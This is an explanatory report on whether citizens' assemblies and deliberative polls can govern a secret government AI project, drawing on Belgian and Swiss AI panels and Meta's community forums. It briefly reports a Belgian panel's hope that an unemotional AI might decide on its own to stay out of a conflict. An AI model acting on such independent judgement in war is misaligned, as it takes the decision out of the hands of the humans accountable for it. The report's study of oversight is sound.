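# Citizens' assemblies on AI and the problem of classified information

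## What a mini-public is and what a secret AI project would withhold from one

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people chosen, usually by lot, to resemble a wider population. Its members learn about a public question, deliberate on it and report a judgement. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly. *Deliberative Engagement* (2025), International IDEA's guide for parliaments, gives the example of Ireland's 2016–17 assembly, which recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion before voters repealed it in a 2018 referendum. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, trace decisions by randomly chosen citizens to ancient Athens and date the practice's revival to the 2010s.

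Governments and AI companies have put questions about AI to mini-publics. It is less clear what a mini-public could do about a secret project, meaning a government-run or government-controlled programme to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) with classified technical details. The people in charge of such a project would secretly decide matters that concern everybody, such as whom the model obeys and what it refuses to do. Letting a mini-public write the principles for these decisions is one way to give the public a say. But a mini-public needs information, and secrecy law forbids the project's staff to share much of it.

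### How a mini-public works

Choosing people by lottery is called sortition. In the most common version, organisers invite a large random sample of people, then draw the final group by lot from those who accept, using quotas (strata) so that the group matches the census. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė compared such processes across countries for the OECD and found a two-stage draw in 59 per cent of cases. The usual strata are gender, age, region and some measure of income and education. Organisers use this method because an open call attracts disproportionately older, male, well-educated and well-off people. Even with quotas, the group can be unrepresentative, because many people decline the invitation and two people of the same age and income may hold opposite views of AI. International IDEA therefore advises organisers to make sure that members start out with a range of attitudes. Secrecy does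 not impair this selection process unless members need a security clearance.

In the learning phase, members read briefing material and question experts. Experts attended meetings in 79 per cent of the processes in the OECD study, and members received introductory reading beforehand in 48 per cent. Only 35 per cent gave members the right to request information and invite speakers, although Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė regard such requests as crucial to winning public trust. Organisers pick the first witnesses, so a member who suspects a slanted selection needs a way to correct it.

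Secrecy most damages a mini-public's access to balanced evidence and its right to call witnesses. Nearly everyone who knows the facts about a secret project works for it or for its overseers. Outside critics could address the members but could hardly contradict an official's claim about a model they had never seen. If the members called the official back, the official could decline to answer.

Deliberation follows, mostly in small groups with a facilitator. The average process in the OECD study took 3.7 full days of meetings spread over 6.6 weeks. Members need that time, and they need to be able to speak freely. This is difficult even in an open process. International IDEA's guide warns that differences in confidence, education and background affect who gets a hearing. The guide also lists as a benefit that members share what they learn with family, friends and colleagues. A member who had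 seen classified information could commit a crime by doing so. Members without access could still talk freely, but they would have less information to discuss.

In the decision phase the members agree on recommendations and hand them to the authority that commissioned the work. They need control over the text, a published report that gives reasons, and a public response from the authority. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data on what happened next for 55 processes. The authority carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of them and none in 11 per cent. They describe this evidence as limited, and it may make the method look more effective than it is, since an authority that ignored a report has little reason to document that. Residents can see whether a council built the cycle lane that an assembly asked for, but nobody outside a secret project could see whether its engineers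 had followed a rule.

The formats differ in size and in what they produce. A citizens' assembly often has 40 to 150 members, meets over several days and writes recommendations. A citizens' panel does similar work with fewer people, often 12 to 60. Some organisers call it a citizens' jury, which can be confused with a trial jury. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give it balanced reading, let it talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. This measures how opinion shifts but produces no jointly written text. A poll could show a secret project what informed citizens prefer, but someone else would have to turn the percentages into a rule.

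### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law or order because its disclosure would harm national security. The United States has three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, ties each level to the harm that officials expect from a leak, from "damage" at the bottom to "exceptionally grave damage" at the top. The order also limits classification to certain subjects, including military plans and weapons, intelligence sources and methods, scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations. Most of the work inside a frontier AI project would fit one of these categories. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking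 or avoid embarrassment, but the official who makes the decision is also the first to judge whether it breaks this rule.

A security clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that a person may receive classified information up to a given level. To receive any of it, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require that particular information for an authorised government task. An analyst with a top secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to read the files on AI. For the most sensitive programmes, agencies also keep separate lists of who may have access.

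The need-to-know rule matters more for citizens than the clearance does. A government could clear every member of a panel and still show them very little, because an official would decide, document by document, what they needed to see. That official might well work for the project under review, unless the rules gave the decision to someone else.

### What governments have said in public

No government appears to have announced a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a government would have good reason to keep such a project quiet. Claims that one does exist also need care. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New Yorker report that Altman, who heads OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017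 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". The officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project.

Comparing AI with the atomic bomb also obscures a difference central to Mint's opinion article *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*. The US government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it, whereas private companies build today's leading AI models. A secret AI project would therefore probably begin with these companies' models and staff, whether by contract or by takeover. Advocates of takeover include Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and opponents include Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As of November 2026, takeover remained a proposal.

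On May 1, 2026, the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their models on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use", with a few general phrases about synthesising data and supporting decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that one of the two network types holds information up to the secret level, and that it was not clear how the department would use the tools. Two months later, the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office addressed what Congress and the public learn about that use.

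Anthropic was missing from the list. Noury (2026) reports in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The dispute was about what a model should refuse to do for a government, and the public could follow it because one party was a private firm willing to go to court. In a government-run project, the same dispute would be an internal matter.

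The Department of Energy comes closer to building models itself. It oversees the US nuclear stockpile, and since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order to speed up scientific discovery with AI. NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, asked companies and universities for information on "Capabilities for Classified AI Development and Deployment" and on self-improving models for physics and engineering. The department's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* lists frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and for NNSA, and agents that run on American companies' models. Tuning an existing model is a much smaller project than training a new frontier model. In August the Department of Energy (2026) also announced, as part of the programme, a family of open-weight science models, whose trained parameters anyone will be able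 to download.

Two presidential directives of June 2026 widened the classified part of AI policy. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets them as a turn to a more cautious, custodial stance after a period of fairly light control over companies. The executive order of June 2 concerns the testing of companies' models. The other directive, national security memorandum NSPM-11, directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It has a classified annex, due within 90 days of signing, whose contents are not public, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI (White House, 2024) also had a classified annex.

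On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the announcement, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the Force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and manage the government's dealings with companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Clayton said it would have 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper federal role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Organised groups thus have a channel to the intelligence chief on AI, but the announcement made no provision for citizens chosen by lot.

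### What a secret project would withhold

These precedents allow a reasonable guess at what a secret project would keep from a mini-public.

The capabilities of its model would be among the first things a secret AI project withheld from a mini-public. The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". The scheme is voluntary for companies, and the order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. But a government that classifies its tests of companies' models is unlikely to publish tests of its own. Members of the mini-public who wanted to write a rule such as "pause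 if the model can do X" would not know whether it could already do X.

The project would probably also keep secret its compute, the chips and electricity used for training, because a rival could use it to judge how large the effort is and how fast it is moving. Outsiders might estimate the total, since large data centres are hard to hide. But they would not learn how the project divides its compute between making the model more capable and making it safe, which is what a mini-public would want to know.

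The case for secrecy is strongest for security measures, because a published description of the defences would help a thief. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that Trump's memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries. Withholding the details limits the mini-public only modestly, since members can demand that outsiders test the defences without knowing how they work themselves.

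Military uses are harder to set aside. A principle on autonomous weapons or surveillance means little to people who do not know what the military does with the model now, and they learn almost nothing about that from the phrase "lawful operational use."

Intelligence about rivals could distort a mini-public's work more than anything else on the list. The usual argument for speed, and for loosening a safety rule, is that a competitor is close behind. An official could make that argument to the members and add that the evidence is classified. In the 2017 episode that Kanchwala describes, intelligence officials heard a claim about China and checked it. A group of twelve or a hundred citizens without access to the intelligence would have had to accept or reject the claim without checking it.

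Value parameters are the choices in a model specification, the document that states how a developer wants its model to behave, that depend on values: whom the model obeys, what it refuses, and whether it may deceive. A project could publish most of these without disclosing anything about its chips or training methods. Governments do not always disclose such choices. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The public learned of this only because The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. This is one contract with one company, but it shows that an agency can keep a value choice from the public even when little about it is technical. Some detail would stay secret for defensible reasons, since an enemy might exploit knowledge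 of exactly when a military model refuses.

### Three designs and five tests

There are at least three ways to bring citizens into such a project, and they respond to the secrecy differently.

- An uncleared assembly sets binding principles. Its members see only public information, but they may write rules on any aspect of the project, including how capable a model it may build and when it must stop. A binding principle is one that the project must follow by law or by enforceable commitment.
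- The same assembly has the same binding power but rules only on value parameters. It leaves capabilities, compute and security to officials.
- A panel of cleared citizens sees classified material and judges the project with that knowledge. Its members cannot tell the public everything they have learned.

A checklist from the Kettering Foundation, reproduced by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, helps explain why anyone would choose the narrower remit. A question suits public deliberation when people must make choices and there is no clear right answer. It is unsuitable when it is solely technical, needs an immediate response, or has already been settled by officials who only want their answer endorsed. Whether a model should obey an unlawful order from a senior official fits the first description well, but how to protect a data centre from theft does not. Whether to stop a training run falls in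 between, because it involves a value judgement about risk but also depends on technical facts that the members may not have, and it may need an answer within hours.

Judging these designs requires comparing them with cases where citizens or other outsiders have already done something similar. Five questions apply to every case.

- What did the members know? This covers the evidence they received, who chose it, whether they could demand more, and whether anyone with access to the facts could challenge it.
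- How representative were they? A lottery with quotas scores well and appointment by officials scores badly. A lottery followed by background checks lies somewhere between, depending on whom the checks remove.
- What authority did they have? The great majority of the processes in the OECD study were advisory. An authority may also promise to reply, or accept a legal duty to reply, without promising to agree. Binding force is rare, and it raises the objection that nobody elected the people who hold it.
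- What could the public see? The possibilities run from broadcast hearings and a full report down to a bare verdict. People who were not in the room need enough to judge whether the process was fair.
- Who checked compliance? Somebody has to find out whether the authority did what it had accepted.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė use four principles: the integrity of the design, the soundness of the deliberation, the influence of the recommendations and the effect on the wider public. Most of the five questions fall within these. Compliance needs separate treatment because their framework deals with public decisions, where journalists, opposition parties and the members themselves can notice a broken promise. Formal checks are limited even for public decisions. Only 7 per cent of the processes they studied had an independent evaluation, and in only 24 per cent did the authority follow up directly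 with the participants after its public response. A secret project would have none of the informal checks. Citizens who set a principle for it would depend on someone with access, such as a cleared inspector (an independent official with a security clearance who examines a secret programme and reports on it), and that person would have to be free to say in public that the project had broken the rule.

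## The Belgian and Swiss citizens' panels on AI

The Belgian foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, and a Swiss university convened a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. Both groups worked from public information and covered AI broadly, from jobs and schools to deepfakes. They are a useful baseline for an assembly on a secret project because they show what ordinary people can produce in four to six days when secrecy is not an obstacle. Neither group could bind the authorities it addressed.

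### The panel for Belgium's EU presidency

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to ask 60 Belgians how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members met in Brussels for six days, spread over three weekends between February and April. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), contains the text they approved, followed by the organisers' account of the method.

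The organisers posted 16,200 invitations to addresses drawn at random from a commercial database of three million residents. They sent half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often, and deliberately over-invited people aged 16 to 25. About 7 per cent of the recipients, 1,170 people, signed up. From these the organisers drew 60 by lot, with quotas for language, region, age, sex, socioeconomic situation, origin and the right to vote in European elections in Belgium. They paid each member 320 euros and arranged childcare for parents and hotel rooms for people who lived far away. All 60 came to the first weekend, and three dropped out later. Of the group, 47 per cent had a higher education, against a target of 41 per cent.

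The organisers set no quota for attitudes to AI, although International IDEA advises seeking a range of them. On the entry questionnaire, members gave the statement that AI has many useful applications an average of 4.9 out of 5. People who see little use for AI were therefore almost absent, even if many members distrusted it.

On the first day the members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, including one in defence. Experts then answered written questions from the members, and other speakers commented on the members' work at the second and third weekends. The list of speakers and advisers has 35 names from universities, hospitals, public agencies and companies. It includes Microsoft twice but no civil liberties organisation. Microsoft also had a seat on the seven-member oversight committee. But the members chose the themes, so the speakers had to respond to their concerns.

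The organisers deliberately left out technical explanations of how AI works, because they thought the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological" and that technical points would soon go out of date. For the same reason, they suggested that the panel describe how AI should develop without telling particular institutions what to do. This choice helps the case for a mini-public on a secret project, since a group that never needed technical details loses less when a government withholds them. But it also has a drawback. The members admitted that they had not fully developed a view of AI's effect on the economy, and some of them put this down to a lack of information, even though most of the relevant facts on that subject were public.

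They approved nine key messages:

- AI should help people at work without replacing them, and the time it saves should go into better work and a better balance with private life.
- Schools should teach pupils to use AI critically, and adults need information campaigns and training close to home.
- Europe should support several AI companies, because a single champion would be another monopoly. The members also wanted the EU to prepare for lost tax revenue and suggested a universal basic income as one avenue to explore.
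- Universities and research centres need more money, both to use AI in science and to keep researchers in Europe.
- Public debate should weigh the energy, water and materials that AI consumes against the environmental problems it may help to solve.
- The law should treat deepfakes and AI-generated fake news as high risk.
- The EU should invest more in AI and defend its own values in how companies build and use it.
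- The EU should lead the way to global agreements on AI.
- Humans should take part throughout a decision that involves AI and should have the last word.

The message on deepfakes was the most specific legal demand, but it came after the Belgian presidency had concluded negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Members were surprised to learn that the Act put deepfakes in a low-risk category.

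On the last afternoon, the organisers asked the members to vote on whether to include each message in the report for the Belgian government and Europe. Members could explain their reasons before each vote. All nine messages passed almost unanimously, with a few abstentions and votes against. The organisers published no vote counts or approval threshold, so the messages cannot be ranked by support. A member could also have agreed to pass on a message without accepting every idea in it. The report describes the dissent. One member argued that making polluters pay would mainly punish research and development, and another asked why AI should pay for its consumption when other communication programmes do not. A third agreed with the message about human involvement but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate.

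#### Defence and security

The members chose defence and security as a sub-theme, and used defence and medicine as their two detailed examples of human involvement. They wanted humans to keep ultimate responsibility in war. They could accept a machine's decision as long as humans had intervened at the input stage and controlled the data it used. This is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike. The members also thought that AI could spare civilians by hitting targets more accurately, and that an unemotional system might sometimes stay out of a conflict. The report records no objection to this last idea, although whether a system would stay out depends entirely on the objectives its designers gave it.

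The panel also asked for a common European cyber defence, basic international rules for AI in armed conflict, and faster detection of foreign deepfakes. It wanted stronger policing of illegal deepfakes but did not discuss how the police themselves use AI. It did not mention classified information or intelligence services, or ask how the public would find out what an army was doing with AI.

Two of their more general demands would still cause trouble for a secret project. They wanted the EU to be able to inspect the data used to train AI models. They also wanted expert advice to governments to be independent and public, with elected officials making the final decision and disclosing how they had used the advice.

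#### Changes in attitude, and the "AI test"

The members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. All answers are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Interest in AI | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
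| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Trust in AI rose sharply, while trust in institutions barely changed. There was no comparison group, and the organisers warn that the figures apply only to this panel. The questionnaire did not test knowledge, so it cannot show whether members became less worried because they understood AI better or because they had met enthusiastic people who work with it. The answers on employment are especially odd, since the members warn of unemployment and a threat to many professions in their own first message. If a secret project supplied most of a panel's evidence, a rise in trust would be weak evidence that the project deserved it.

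The "AI test" in the same report was a trial of software for documenting deliberation, not a test of the members' knowledge. The organisers recorded some of the discussions, transcribed them with Microsoft tools and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to summarise them by theme. The summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes and only occasionally missed details. Recordings from a laptop in the middle of the table were sometimes too poor to transcribe, but individual microphones worked very well. A panel that discussed classified information could use such a tool only on a network approved for that information.

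#### What happened to the messages

The organisers planned a ceremony for 25 May 2024, at which the federal government, the European institutions, companies and civil society would respond. The report predates that ceremony, so it contains no official reply. It also mentions no commitment by the ministry to answer each message in writing or publish a progress report. The members asked for follow-up in their introduction, writing that decision makers should now do their share of the work. The organisers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came, so the public had little chance to apply pressure.

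### The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

The AI centre of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. No public authority commissioned it. Demoscan, an association that specialises in sortition, designed and ran the assembly, and the centre paid for it together with Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a private foundation. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the four days of meetings, held over two weekends in November 2025, and a survey that preceded them.

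The organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. It also asked whether the recipient would attend an assembly. They received 734 answers, and 177 people, about 2.5 per cent of those contacted, offered to take part. The organisers then drew 40 members by lot, weighting each volunteer's chances to bring the group close to targets for age, sex, education and political position. They also tried to balance the cantons.

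Unusually, the report shows how the pool changed at each stage. People with a university-level education made up 44 per cent of respondents, 49 per cent of volunteers and 37.5 per cent of those drawn. People who placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) made up 11 per cent of respondents, 7 per cent of volunteers and 8 per cent of those drawn. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt unfamiliar with AI. They asked all respondents how they felt about AI and could have used the answers to balance the group, but the report lists no such target.

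#### The survey and the evidence

The survey measured opinion before any deliberation. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents highly trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, while 42 per cent highly trusted Swiss public authorities and only 10 per cent highly trusted technology companies. Seventy per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Eighty-one per cent were worried about hacking and other malicious uses, and 63 per cent about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The respondents were a self-selected tenth of the people contacted, so these figures are at best a rough guide to opinion in the region.

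Members then heard from far fewer named speakers than in Belgium. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, gave the introduction on the first day and spoke again on the second. Two members of the Swiss parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, discussed digital sovereignty, regulation and data security. Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ also gave a presentation.

The head of the organising centre was also the main teacher. The assembly later asked for long-term funding for AI research and named as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss AI model that EPFL researchers help to develop. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Since the public already trusted universities most, members might well have made the same proposal after hearing other speakers. But their ratings are a poor check for missing evidence, because people seldom notice when an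 argument has been left out.

#### From issues to proposals

Members held a preference vote at the end of the second day that left eight groups of issues, which they merged and cut to five on the third day. On the fourth day they drafted proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large, and voted to settle disagreements over the final set. Staff edited the text on a large screen in front of everyone. The report gives no tally for any of the 20 proposals. The nearest measure of support it gives is satisfaction with the final report as a whole, which averaged 10.4 out of 11 with no negative ratings.

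The first issue was the role of the state. The assembly asked for a new federal AI office to define and carry out a national strategy. It also wanted politicians, experts and citizens to assess together how the strategy was working, possibly through further citizens' assemblies. This is the only proposal in either country that gives ordinary people a part in checking compliance.

The members proposed a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and money for retraining. They wanted public education about AI and more funding for sport, theatre and other activities where people meet in person. They also proposed a label that certifies human-made works and a right for authors to refuse AI's use of their work. Finally, they wanted legislation and an independent audit body to support responsible practice.

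The members paid less attention to the danger of uncontrolled AI than the survey would suggest. In the preamble they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on the decisions AI systems make on their own, but none of the 20 proposals turns this into a concrete rule about what a developer may build. Four days may have been too short to develop a general principle into an enforceable one, as anyone writing binding principles for a secret project would need to do.

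The proposals cover security only as a matter of crime and contain nothing on military AI, intelligence services or state secrecy. The assembly wanted a federal task force of government members, police and independent experts to fight cybercrime that AI makes worse. Members agreed to keep their small-group discussions confidential, which is a common way to help people speak freely and carries none of the legal penalties of classification.

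Thirty-nine members answered the exit survey. On average they reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the shift was statistically significant, although the final report does not give its size. As in Belgium, the organisers measured attitudes and published no test of knowledge. Both groups grew more favourable, which is suggestive, but their members had volunteered to spend several days on AI and had heard largely from people who work with it.

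The organisers offered the proposals as a working basis for academic, institutional and political debate. No authority had asked for them, so none had promised to reply. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, which announced the results, mentions no response from the federal or cantonal governments. In it, Salathé said he hoped to extend the process to all of Switzerland's language regions.

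### Calls for official assemblies in 2026

Several people and organisations called in 2026 for assemblies with a firmer link to official decisions. None of the national or global assemblies they proposed appears to have met. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has called for an official assembly on AI.

The closest thing to an official assembly on AI is the Brussels region's fourth climate assembly, which is on a related subject, responsible and sustainable digital technology. About 65 residents were to meet for it in autumn 2026. Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that two staff members of FARI, a Brussels AI institute, advise the assembly and that its recommendations will go to the regional government.

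Campaigners want to attach citizens' assemblies to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the UN to identify questions for public deliberation and to invite assemblies around the world to report to the next dialogue, in 2027. It also asked for the public to take part in any mechanism that reviews governments' commitments. The campaign, called the Citizens' Track on AI, began with a roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute, where Connected by Data (2026) was one of a dozen co-organisers.

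*A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies's summary of the campaign's white paper, proposes that leaders of AI governance bodies create "docking points", fixed places in their procedures where they hear and consider the results of public deliberation. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for the institutions that connect them to global talks. A docking point would require a body to hear the results but not to follow them.

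It is also uncertain what the assemblies would connect to. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticizes a "glaring lack of clarity" about the purpose of the UN dialogue and its relation to other processes. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Preparatory work had begun by September 2026, when the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

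Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, has argued for a global assembly since at least 2023. That year, in Fortune, she, Andrew Sorota and the political scientist Hélène Landemore imagined one running alongside local assemblies. They pointed to a precedent in the EU's Conference on the Future of Europe, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens each.

Tang's newer argument is about the speed of AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang, compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt from game theory. Hunters who stay together catch a stag that feeds them all for days. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, but each will chase a hare if they doubt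 that the others will stay. In the essay, the stag is a shared slowdown that leaves time to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

If the comparison holds, the racers need only assurance that the others are slowing down too, not a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems, which would supply some of the verification. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds. The essay therefore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

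The argument holds only if governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. A government that believes a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance will race even when it is sure the others would stop, and no witness can change that. An assembly also could not vouch for a classified project that barred outside evaluators or forbade them to speak.

There may also be too little time for a global in-person process. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by one of the three people who wrote the 2023 proposal, still calls such a process the right choice if there were a few years to spare, but doubts there are.

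A proposal for the United States deals more directly with a model's values. In *Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kevin Frazier suggests a nationally representative council of 100 people who serve for two years. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool that included drafts by frontier AI companies, rather than write their own. That would suit people who can compare values but have never drafted rules for software, and two years is far longer than the few days the Belgian and Swiss members had. But experts in government and industry would compile the training material, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably help to vet it. The council would therefore depend on the government for its evidence and partly on the companies for its options. If the government were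 also running the project that had to follow the chosen constitution, the members would need the right to call their own witnesses and to reject every draft in the pool.

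## Deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents

A deliberative poll can include the comparison group that the Belgian panel lacked, which helps to show how much of a change in opinion came from the meetings. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has now run more than 150 of these polls. Three of them were about how chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) should behave. Meta ran the first two, which it called Community Forums, with the lab in 2023 and 2024. Six companies took part in the latest, in November 2025.

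### From the first survey to the second

The 2023 forum shows how the method works, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports its results item by item. The polling firm YouGov first surveyed about 4,000 adults each in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third said they would like to join an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers and put another 1,502 in a control group, who would answer both surveys without joining a discussion.

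The briefing material gave background on 38 proposals and arguments for and against them. An advisory committee vetted it and supplied many of the experts. Over a weekend in October, 1,545 people met by video in small groups, each in their own country and language. Software facilitated the discussions by managing the speaking queue, prompting people who had stayed silent, intervening if someone was uncivil and moving the group through the proposals. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for the experts, who held competing views and answered in plenary sessions. The participants and 1,108 members of the control group then took the second survey.

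One of the proposals was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to give the best experience, even if the person is not informed. People rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The average among American participants fell from 5.11 to 4.15. Among American controls it fell from 5.14 to 4.77. The effect of the forum is the change among participants minus the change among controls:

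(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues get −0.595 from unrounded averages. The drop among people who had discussed nothing was therefore more than a third as large as the drop among participants. Perhaps the first survey had made them think about the subject, or they had read about chatbots in the meantime.

This subtraction is valid only if the participants would have changed as the controls did if they had stayed at home. That assumption may not hold, because only 39 per cent of the people invited to the discussions attended, while 74 per cent of the controls completed their much lighter task, and people who give up a weekend to talk about AI may be readier to change their minds. In describing the recruitment, Chang and colleagues also do not say that people were randomly assigned to be invited or to serve as controls. They found that the two groups'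 opinions before the event were close in three countries but differed significantly on 13 of 36 ratings in Germany.

The sample is also less random than the textbook method requires, because YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys. About 60 per cent of the participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests they were unusually curious. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and call the results generalisable to each country's population. That claim is too strong, since such weights cannot correct for an interest in AI.

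### What people wanted from chatbots

The table gives the largest net shift in each country in 2023. The figure for German participants can be calculated from the other two in its row.

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Controls | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.148 |
| Germany | Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.009 |
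| Spain | Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.987 |
| United States | Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −0.96 | −0.37 | −0.595 |

The German result is the least convincing. More than half of the net shift comes from the control group, which became less favourable without deliberating. The controls also started 0.7 points above the participants, and a gap like that can shrink by chance when people answer again.

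With 36 ratings per country and a 5 per cent threshold for significance, about two ratings would show a significant change by chance even if the forum had no effect. Four did in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. The evidence that deliberation changed American opinion is therefore weak overall, although the result on past conversations also meets a stricter 1 per cent threshold.

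Final opinions can be informative even when deliberation barely changed them. After the discussions, between 64 and 79 per cent of participants, depending on the country, opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user. More than 70 per cent in each country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance.

Other answers would be hard to turn into a rule. The forum asked how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. More than nine in ten participants in every country wanted it to do so at least once, but no option won a majority. In the United States, 39 per cent chose a notice at registration, 37 per cent periodic reminders and 19 per cent a reminder with every response, so a developer could claim public support for any of the three.

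Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the forum as a complement to the advice the company gets from experts and other stakeholders. The public's view was therefore one input among several, and Meta could decide how much weight to give it. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment went further by training a model on principles drawn from public input.

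### From chatbots to agents

A year later, in October 2024, Meta and the lab held a forum on AI agents with nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. Participants discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) lists consent, transparency and humanlike behaviour among the trade-offs they weighed. The summary gives no figures for how opinion shifted and mentions no product change by Meta.

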